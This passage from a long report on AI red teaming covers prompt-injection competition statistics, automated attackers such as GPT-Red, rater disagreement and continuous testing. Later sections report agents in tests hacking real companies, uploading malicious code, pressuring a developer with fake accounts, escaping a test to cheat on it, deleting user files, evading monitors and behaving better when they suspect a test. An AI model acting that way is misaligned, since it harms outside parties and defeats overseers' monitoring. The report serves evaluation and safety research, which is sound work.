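This concentration makes the published margins of error too narrow. For agents that use tools, the paper reports a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% range from 4.68% to 4.96%. A range that narrow is justified only if every attempt is independent, but one person's attempts are related, like prompts from one template. The 50 most active people averaged about 4,800 attempts each. If results from the same person had a correlation of just 0.01, the correction for related prompts would reduce the 271,588 attempts to the equivalent of roughly 6,000 independent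 ones.

The gap between 0.5% and 8.5% would remain after that correction, but smaller gaps may not. Gray Swan could check this by randomly splitting the competitors in its existing data into two groups and comparing the two groups' rankings. This would come closer to testing reproducibility than anything in the published results, although both groups would still have used the same website and judges.

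Competitors could also choose which models to attack. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and attacks did not have clearly higher success rates on the models that faced more people. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking reflects the models more than the attention they received. But the number of people is only a rough measure of effort, because one person might attack a model twice and another 2,000 times. The organisers of the 2025 challenge also warn that attacks on OpenAI's o3 may have succeeded more often because they added it late, when competitors already had attacks that worked on other models.

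The competition was easier for attackers than real life in some ways. Competitors could read the agent's conversation up to the point where they inserted their text, and they knew the exact action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked developers to switch off any separate filters. A stranger emailing the furniture shop would know much less and would also have to get past the shop's filters.

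For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That is too strong, because the rates average attempts by experts and beginners, and an expert with the same knowledge could do much better than the average. Competitors also had only one turn per attempt, while a real customer could write to the shop again after reading its reply.

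Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and commented on its design and on the paper. Hiding the models' names protects against some kinds of favouritism, but not against bias in the choice of scenarios. The British and American government institutes were also involved, which offers some reassurance.

### Later rounds and comparison over time

Gray Swan now repeats the competition regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an open-model developer, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026.

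Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 includes results from a one-week round with 11 new scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.19% to 14.29%. The rules allowed each person at most one successful attack per scenario and model, so nobody could add successes by making small changes to an attack that worked. The table compares that round with two other tests whose results Anthropic published in June and July. One reused attacks from the first round of 2026. The other used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, against coding agents.

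| Model | One-week competition, per attempt | Stored attacks, within 15 attempts | Shade on coding agents, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | 5.9% | 0.31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | 5.5% | 7.03% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | Not comparable | 12.71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% | 20.8% | Not reported |

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were about equally resistant in both the competition and the tests with stored attacks, and GPT-5.5 was easier to attack. However, Shade's attacks succeeded over 20 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. In the competition's coding scenarios, the rates for these two models were 0.41% and 0.1%, a much smaller gap. Two models that seem equally safe against human competitors can look very different against a particular program, which is a reason to report both kinds of test. Anthropic, which published these results, tested its own models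 without their extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had theirs switched on.

Because the scenarios change between rounds, success rates from different rounds cannot be compared directly. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% in the first competition and Opus 4.8 had 0.19% in the one-week round, but the scenarios and the rule about repeated successes had also changed. The comparison between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 is better because both models faced the same scenarios and rules in the same week. Their rates of 1.41% and 0.19% are good evidence that the newer model is harder to attack. The size of the improvement is less certain because competitors had already attacked Sonnet 4.6 in an earlier round, and some may have arrived with attacks that suited it.

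Stored attacks stay the same from one model to the next, but they go out of date. The 2025 challenge produced a collection of 4,700 attacks, and most of the models tested that year failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. By mid-2026, Claude models resisted these attacks so well that their scores barely differed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company has stopped using the 2025 collection and now reports results on 1,130 attacks from the first round of 2026, in 28 scenarios.

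The 2.0% success rate for Opus 5 mentioned earlier comes from that newer collection. But when Anthropic published that figure in July, it was still setting up the live competition for Opus 5. The 2.0% therefore measures how often attacks developed against other models worked on Opus 5, and people attacking Opus 5 directly might succeed more often. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave its partner companies the attacks on their own models and on open models, so some later improvement may apply only to similar attacks.

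By September 2026 the collection had changed again, to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, according to Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic no longer reports scores for models targeted in a competition because, it says, they tend to do worse on the resulting attacks, which were often tailored to them. This makes comparisons within the new table fairer, but it removes some of the older models that could have helped readers compare one version of the collection with the next. Anthropic also began requiring outside testers to leave its blocking filters on, and in some scenarios a filter passes the request to an older model. A lower score in September than in July could therefore come from the new attacks, the filters or the new model.

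Gray Swan could make its rounds easier to compare by keeping a few secret scenarios and a few old models in every round, much as exam boards repeat some questions from one year to the next. If attackers did better against an unchanged model, the organisers would know that the attackers had improved or the new scenarios were easier.

In November 2026, Reflection reported that its Beam model was taking part in a three-week Gray Swan competition against agents as companies offer them to customers. The results should be more relevant to a buyer than those from tests with safeguards switched off, but they may be harder to reproduce because companies can change these agents at any time.

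## What practitioners report about the role of human judgement

Before anyone could attack an agent in Gray Swan's competitions, people had to write the scenarios, decide which actions counted as harmful and set the judges' pass marks. A company's own red team has to make similar decisions. Developers who describe their red teaming usually say it needs human judgement, but that covers several kinds of work, and programs have taken over some much more than others.

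The furniture shop's test involves at least six decisions:

| Decision | At the furniture shop | What programs could do by 2026 | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms matter | Undeserved refunds and leaked addresses | Write detailed instructions for a harm that someone has named | Name the harms |
| Who the attacker is | A stranger who sends up to 200 emails | Write attacks in the manner of an expert or an ordinary user | Set the attacker's goals, access and budget |
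| How to attack | Instructions hidden in an attachment | Invent, test and revise attacks | Check that the attacks are realistic |
| Whether an output is harmful | Whether the shop owed the refund | Check accounts and files, and apply a written standard to text | Write the standard and check samples |
| How severe a failure is | Whether a leaked address is worse than a lost $200 | Sort findings into levels | Define the levels |
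| Whether to release the system | Whether to let the agent answer customers | Apply a limit that someone has set | Set the limit and answer for the decision |

### What developers write about their own red teams

In January 2025, Microsoft's red team published eight lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. One is that automation can help a team cover more of the possible risks, and the next is that the human element is crucial. The first lesson on the list is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it, which a team must do before it can choose which harms to test for or which attackers to imitate. Another is that testers can break a system without the calculations on a model's internals that some automated attacks use.

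Experience with 100 products is good evidence of what skilled testers find useful, but weaker evidence that people are necessary. Showing that would require running an automated attacker on the same products and comparing the findings. Professional attackers also have a reason to think their own work matters, while companies that build automated attackers have the opposite incentive. Both groups choose which of their results to publish.

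Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes how specialists first write down a threat model and probe the system by hand. They standardise their method as they learn what works, and a language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations on their attacks. Anthropic used this approach for national-security risks and election misinformation, and brought in outside groups with expertise in subjects such as child safety and extremism.

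Anthropic acknowledges in the same account that most of its red teaming was in English and from the perspective of people in the United States. This admission is more convincing than a company's praise for its own methods, since Anthropic gained nothing by making it. A model that writes variations on English attacks will not make up for the absence of a Tamil speaker. Anthropic had worked with Singapore's government on a project in four languages, including Tamil, partly to address this focus on English and the United States.

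OpenAI once gave a similar reason for combining human and automated red teaming. It wrote that automated attackers could produce many examples but tended either to repeat known strategies or to come up with new ones that did not work. By July 2026, OpenAI's own results had made that description look out of date.

### Programs that invent attacks

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a language model, also called GPT-Red, to attack other models. GPT-Red earned a reward when its prompt injection made a defending model fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind.

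Researchers rebuilt scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which GPT-Red had not trained on. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people.

The size of that gap depends on what the 13% measures. In the original competition, people beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. They are unlikely to have beaten GPT-5.1 in far fewer, so the 13% is probably an average over people or attacks rather than the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. The same distinction arose with the search program, which succeeded in 69% of scenarios while a crowd succeeded in all of them. GPT-Red clearly outperforms a typical competitor, but its 84% may not exceed the success rate of all competitors combined.

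Another result from the same scenarios better shows how far programs have come. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without practising on the target. It did better when it could practise, and GPT-Red did better still.

GPT-Red has also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the agent and a simulated copy to practise on. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. This showed that its attacks can work outside a laboratory. But the goals were fixed in advance, so the exercise did not test whether GPT-Red could identify for itself what would hurt the machine's owner or customers.

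OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, which imitates the target's own reasoning. In some tests the attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Human competitors in the Arena had also faked agents' reasoning, but GPT-Red evidently found the attack without people supplying the idea.

Programs are also faster and cheaper. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that takes a tester's goals in ordinary language and sets up the attacks itself. Given 68 goals, it ran 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, work that the paper says normally takes weeks. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that generating a successful attack on an AI agent costs no more than $0.10.

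Building an automated red-teaming test can take a lot of human work. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents what it calls an autonomous attacker, along with more than 50 simulated environments. Seventeen red-teaming specialists spent over 16,000 hours on the project across 20 months. They designed a separate judge by hand for each of 3,876 attack tasks, and people reviewed the attacks for quality and practicality. Once such a platform exists, others can reuse it with little effort, so the human work per attack falls. But much of the work has moved from writing attacks to deciding what the attacker should attempt and how to tell whether it succeeded.

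People also still find weaknesses that remain after a model is trained against an automated attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which a user types into the chat. Attacks that people wrote for Gray Swan's competition worked on Sol in 3.1% of single attempts. Those were indirect injections, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, a developer who looked only at the first rate would be too confident. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red teams.

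Humans' advantage over automated attackers in inventing attacks is shrinking quickly, and in scenarios with a fixed goal, probably only the best human attackers still have it. It is likely to shrink further because automated attackers improve whenever their underlying models do, as OpenAI pointed out when describing an earlier one.

### Failures outside the model

Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teaming, however good the attacker is, wrongly focuses on flaws in a model, when many failures come from the way an organisation builds and uses the whole system. They want red teams to take part at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement, and to ask "What did we do, or not do, that could lead to failure" in real conditions.

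For the furniture shop, a test of the model would show that it follows instructions in attachments. In a wider review, reviewers would ask why the agent can pay $200 without approval, whether anybody checks the refunds it has paid, and what it does when the order records are unavailable. They might also ask whether the shop needs an AI agent for refunds at all. Even a perfect attacker might never raise that last question, because its goal assumes that the agent exists.

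Majumdar and colleagues conclude that red teams need several kinds of expertise. Technical staff are best placed to find flaws in the model, policy specialists can spot conflicts with regulations, and people who know the field can judge the effects on customers. They also cite research that found most employees who do red teaming have little training in linguistic, cultural, historical, legal or ethical questions.

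The paper supports its argument with examples but reports no experiment in which a mixed team found more than a technical one. Automated testing has also advanced since 2025. GPT-Red and DTap's attacker both work on agents with tools, files and accounts, so they can find failures that a test of the model alone would miss. The criticism remains strong for failures that involve staff, incentives or a bad decision to use AI, because a simulated inbox doesn't include these.

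### How the team and its instructions change the findings

A team's membership can change its results even when the attacks stay the same. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher average harm scores than men did, both for harm to themselves and for harm to others. If a red team counts every image above a certain score as a failure, a team of women would tend to report more failures than a team of men reviewing the same images.

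People may also notice different things when the subject is their own group. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), participants tried to make models produce stereotypes about groups they belonged to. In interviews, they described how discriminatory answers that might have seemed shocking but distant became a personal threat. The interviews show more about how the work affected participants' view of AI than about how many failures they found. They also suggest that the work can be hard on the people best placed to do it.

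Some researchers have tried to get the benefit of varied testers without recruiting them. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, 2025) used a program to rewrite attacks from the point of view of either a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user. In the best case, attacks succeeded about 2.4 times as often as those of an existing automated method, and the prompts stayed as varied. This is good evidence that personas make automated attacks more effective. To show that a program using a persona finds the same problems as a real member of that group, researchers would have to give both the same task and compare the results.

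A red team's results depend on its members' skill as well as their background. In the Arena, about a tenth of the competitors accounted for most of the successes, so a team without those people would have made the models look much safer.

As part of their study of how wording affects attacks, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions only asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and divided it into categories. The time allowed ranged from half an hour to two weeks. Two teams testing the same system for the same harm could receive almost entirely different instructions.

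Their simulated attacks show why it is hard to decide how detailed the instructions should be. When the instructions for attacking the open model GLM-5.2 named only "physical harm", 13.9% of attacks succeeded. When they named loss of life, or a particular poison, only about 5% did, apparently because the model has stronger safeguards against such requests. Across all five models, the pattern for psychological harm was different, with 20.7% of attacks succeeding under the broadest wording, 16.0% under the middle level and 22.7% under the most specific. A manager who tested only for the worst known danger could get a reassuring result from a model that fails more often on vaguer requests. Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms of one kind is evidence about the instructions as well as the model.

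### How often experts disagree about harm

A program can check the accounts to see whether the shop's agent paid an undeserved refund, but experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer to someone thinking about suicide was safe.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same scoring guide. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce, their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on which quality of the response they were rating, below the 0.40 that the researchers treat as the usual minimum. They agreed least on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most.

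With only three psychiatrists, one with unusual views could lower these scores a lot. But the disagreements followed a pattern. On some qualities, one psychiatrist's ratings were consistently higher than another's, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists said their ratings reflected different ideas of good care. One put immediate safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third paid most attention to cultural background.

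Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much higher agreement on the same subject. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one, and their agreement was 0.77 on a similar scale. An AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. They had trained together and received feedback as they went, which probably raised their agreement.

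The form they used probably matters more. Its 30 items described particular behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts when the user seemed to be at risk. The rules classed a failure to ask as "High Potential for Harm". A psychiatrist who thought that a direct question might drive some people away could still apply this rule correctly. High agreement therefore shows that clinicians, and now programs, can follow the same detailed standard, but not that clinicians would have written the same one. Bentley and colleagues note that no universal guidelines exist for what a chatbot must do.

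Without such a form, even the choice of expert can affect the result. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the author and one clinician agreed on the safety of 47 of 50 answers, but that clinician's agreement with a second clinician was only 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was low partly because the statistic falls when most answers get the same label. The AI judges were more lenient than the clinicians, so automating the verdicts would have made the medical AI look safer. Such errors make success rates hard to compare.

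### What an average hides

Researchers usually deal with disagreement by averaging ratings or taking a majority vote. This works when raters share a standard and make random mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out, but it can fail badly when raters have different standards.

Suppose two clinicians rate three replies to a person in distress from 1 to 5. One clinician wants the chatbot to give a crisis line's number immediately, and the other wants it to keep the person talking first:

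| Reply | First clinician | Second clinician | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the number immediately | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Keeps the person talking | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Offers vague sympathy | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The three replies have the same average score, although both clinicians have a clear favourite and neither would choose the vague one. Asking 1,000 more clinicians who divide in the same way would make the average more precise but no more useful. A majority vote has a similar problem. If 30% of people find an answer harmful for a reason that matters to them, a larger sample will only make it more certain that the majority rates the answer safe.

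Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, 2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement among annotators, each with a different remedy. They studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety, and built a simple model of the rules each person seemed to follow.

Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. Better training could correct that. Other raters found a gap in the policy, which did not say whether a chatbot may change the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The developer could close that gap by rewriting the policy.

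The remaining cause of disagreement between raters is a difference in values, which neither training nor clearer wording will remove. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before changing the subject. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some answers unsafe even though the overall majority had passed them. They also warn that the causes overlap, because clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between values.

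Differences between groups explain only part of the disagreement. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were. The raters' backgrounds and psychological traits predicted about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts predicted 27%. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so people would probably agree more about a typical set. A red team that recruited one person from every group would still miss much of the disagreement, because people within a group differ too.

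A red team can show how raters differ by publishing the spread of ratings next to the average and asking those who disagree to explain why. Somebody must then decide which view the product should follow, or whether it should behave differently for different users.

### Severity and release

Programs can already sort failures by severity. The system that ran 7,727 trials in three hours labelled 232 of its findings critical and matched findings to compliance rules without help. In Bentley and colleagues' study, an AI judge applied levels of harm that people had defined. A program could also rank a leaked address as more serious than a lost $200 for the furniture shop, but only by relying on somebody's view of how much customers' privacy matters to them and to the shop.

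The decision to release a system can also be partly automatic. The shop could have a program block any new version on which more than 1% of attacks succeed. That would prevent a manager from ignoring a bad result the night before a launch. But someone has to choose the 1%, and decide what to do when a version meets the limit but fails in a way nobody expected. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes handing that decision to a program.

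### A limit of the tools or of the task

The claim that automated red teaming cannot replace human judgement rests partly on the limits of present tools, and that part is becoming less true. Programs now beat most people at inventing attacks towards a fixed goal. They can also replace people in applying a detailed standard to many answers, provided that people check the programs' errors.

Imagining new kinds of harm and new attackers lies in between. People supplied the goals in all of these automated tests, so the results are little evidence of whether a program could have thought of a harm missing from the list. The task doesn't obviously require a person, and a better program might soon do it well. Developers could test this by giving people and programs the same unfamiliar system, without any goals, and asking independent experts which of the reported harms were real and new.

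Deciding which harms matter most, and how much risk is acceptable, is different because the task itself requires human judgement, and better tools will not change that. Suppose a program could predict exactly how every psychiatrist would rate every answer. The developer would then know precisely how they disagree, but would still have to decide whose standard to use. The developer could let the program make that choice too, but only by first judging that the program's choice should count.

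Human judgement can be unreliable, and adding a person to an automated test does not necessarily make the test sound. The three psychiatrists were careful experts, yet a chatbot's safety rating would have depended on which of them the developer asked. If the furniture shop automates the attacks, its managers will have more time for the questions they must still answer themselves, such as how many leaked addresses a year they would be prepared to justify to their customers.

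## Evidence from systems in use and from continuous testing

Once the furniture shop's agent is answering real customers, the managers can compare its failures with what the red team found. OpenAI and Anthropic had many chances to make that comparison in 2026, when they disclosed a series of cases in which their AI agents did things nobody had intended. The best-known cases happened during the companies' own tests, without any attack by an outsider. The agents often had weaker safeguards than customers get, and their actions reached real websites and people.

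### What happened, and what earlier tests had covered

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability, and by September it had found four such incidents. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 outside systems installed it.

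Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident came to light in August, while staff were gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that claim in September, partly because Mythos 5 had usually kept attacking when researchers edited the transcript to make the targets look more real.

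Tests before release had picked up a milder version of this behaviour. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. It also reported the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, but that result had no bearing on these incidents, which involved no prompt injection. Anthropic concedes that its testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules.

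The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident while testing Mythos 5 in July. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access so that it would have the tools a real attacker would have. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

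One of OpenAI's incidents became public when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed in July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test to cheat on it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. OpenAI had already seen "early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways", according to a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

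In a fourth case, several developers using GPT-5.6 reported that it had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written summary. The summary also says that OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. If the warning covered deletions, OpenAI's tests had found the problem, and the losses resulted from the decision to release the model anyway.

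### Why a list of incidents gives no failure rate

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tasks agents carried out over the same period and how many similar cases went unnoticed.

Suppose the furniture shop's repaired agent passes 300 independent test emails, which puts its harm rate below about 1%. In its first month with real customers, it pays 40 undeserved refunds. That count alone doesn't show whether the test result was right, because the harm rate also depends on how many emails the agent answered. If it answered 50,000, the rate is 0.08%, which is consistent with the test. If it answered 1,000, the rate is 4%, and either the test was misleading or the customers' emails were unlike the test emails.

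Even a known total may be the wrong one to divide by. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,000, or about one in 23,500. All four incidents involved seven out of 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because the wider search included many transcripts in which the model was doing something else. The most useful total would be the number of runs in which the internet was open by mistake and the exercise had no permitted solution. None of these figures would apply to customers, who mostly do not ask Claude to hack anything and who use it with safeguards on.

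AISI's figure of 9 in 43 runs is a proper rate, about 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. It applies to one model, tested with its hacking safeguards off and with internet access.

The count of failures is uncertain too. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers uncovered the full scale of another OpenAI incident, in which agents used a German wiki as a message board. The number of publicly known cases also depends on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes minor cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website, that another developer might not have disclosed. OpenAI acknowledged that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and promised a framework, though some safety researchers told Fortune that a voluntary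 one would not be enough.

Monitoring could supply better incident counts, but it may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If a developer's monitoring gets worse, a fall in its incident count is little evidence that incidents have become rarer.

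A single incident still shows that a failure is possible, and the developer can check its records to see whether any test covered it. Anthropic's check exposed a gap in coverage, which is a more useful finding than a general verdict that red teaming failed. Showing that a test's result was wrong, rather than that no test covered the failure, would require finding failures that fall within the claim it tested and happen more often than the result allowed.

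### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It can make test results a less reliable guide to behaviour in use, because a model that behaves better when a situation looks like a test will appear safer than it is.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 96% of tests correctly, its measured misbehaviour rate will be 4% of 2%, or 0.08%, which is 25 times too low. A test of 500 tasks would find no misbehaviour about two-thirds of the time, and the rule of three would then put the rate below 0.6%.

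AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though considering this possibility is weaker than recognizing an evaluation. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state and found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. The rates for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

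Neither figure shows how much better or worse the model behaved as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this objection to Anthropic's system card, which gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. The direction is not obvious, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may behave worse. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation while it was attacking real systems.

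One way to measure the effect is to give a model the same task with and without a statement that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with an artificial task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may also understate the effect, since Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test in some runs without the extra line.

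The same doubt applies to the improvement in Anthropic's newer models. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether later models do better because of their training or because they recognise the test. This matters to anyone who relies on those models, because only an improvement from training can be expected to carry over to real use.

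A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens a clean result much more than it weakens a failure. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt AISI's exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

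### Testing every new version

A red team that tests a model once before release can't keep up with new versions, new attacks and incidents. In continuous red teaming, the testers repeat a cycle:

1. They keep the attacks that worked and rerun them on each new version as regression tests, several times each.
2. They run new adaptive campaigns against that version, with the same attacker, budget and judge as last time.
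3. They turn each incident into a test, and check that the version involved in the incident fails it.
4. They keep some attacks secret from the developers, so that nobody can train the model or tune a filter on them.

The shop would also have to run the cycle on a schedule, because its supplier can update the model without notice.

Regression tests are the cheapest part and the easiest to misread. Suppose the shop's first red team collects 80 attacks that work every time. It gives 40 to the developers and keeps 40 secret. The testers then try all 80 on two later versions and run ten new campaigns against each version:

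| Version | Known attacks that work | Secret attacks that work | New campaigns that get a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Second | 14 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Third | 2 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 7 of 10 |

The three columns together show that the developers mostly blocked the particular emails they had seen. The failure rate on the known attacks falls from 100% to 5%, which would look like excellent progress on its own, but fixing the underlying weakness would also have stopped the secret attacks. If the failure rate had fallen on both the known and secret attacks but not in the new campaigns, that would mean the repair had worked and attackers had found another way in.

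Something like this may have happened with Anthropic's blackmail tests, in which models from several developers took harmful actions in invented office scenarios. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on the original tests and presents new case studies in which agents altered records or hid a change to code. A developer who only reran the blackmail tests would have missed these failures. Because they differ from the original failures, they do not show that the progress was only patching.

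Anthropic's response to its hacking incidents illustrates the third step. It rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and added it to its standard pre-release tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, so it can serve as a positive control. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

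A test built from a single incident is narrow, however. Anthropic also replayed three of the incidents to just before a harmful step and let other models, including Opus 5, take the next turn. Opus 5 always refused to continue in one incident, refused about half the time in another, and almost never refused in the third. If Anthropic had kept only the first of these as a regression test, it would have concluded that Opus 5 no longer had the problem.

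Incidents can also change a developer's conclusions. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the disclosures about its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program the company had also built, which blocks an agent in real time if it aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic tested other monitors, which review transcripts afterwards, on the three incidents it had studied closely, and found that they would have missed the most serious one.

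Running a new red-teaming campaign on each version of a system is expensive, but it measures something closer to what an attacker would face than repeating old attacks does. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time AISI's red team needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is roughly a 40-fold increase, but AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

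A new version of a model can also get worse in some areas. In September 2026 Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 and found that the newer model did better in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. A tester who reran only the tests for last year's worst problem would have seen the improvement and missed both declines.

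Changing a test to fix its problems makes results harder to compare over time. After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the exercises. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed around the end of September. The changes were necessary, but they may make the exercises less like real use and easier for a model to recognise as tests, because the agents had been given internet access to mirror a real attacker's tools. AISI could estimate how much the changes affect results by running an old model through both versions of an exercise, provided the old version no longer connects to the real internet.

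The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary but should no longer be the main means of control, and that developers should depend more on gradual release, live data from systems in use and good handling of incidents. This would help with failures that testers did not imagine, but would do little to prevent harms that are unacceptable even once.

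### Who does the testing, and on what terms

Until recently, outside evaluators have had limited access. Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. The terms for Mythos 5.2 were similar, and METR tested an early snapshot. Both exercises assessed how well the models could do AI research, so they were not red teaming, but a red team working on those terms would face the same limits.

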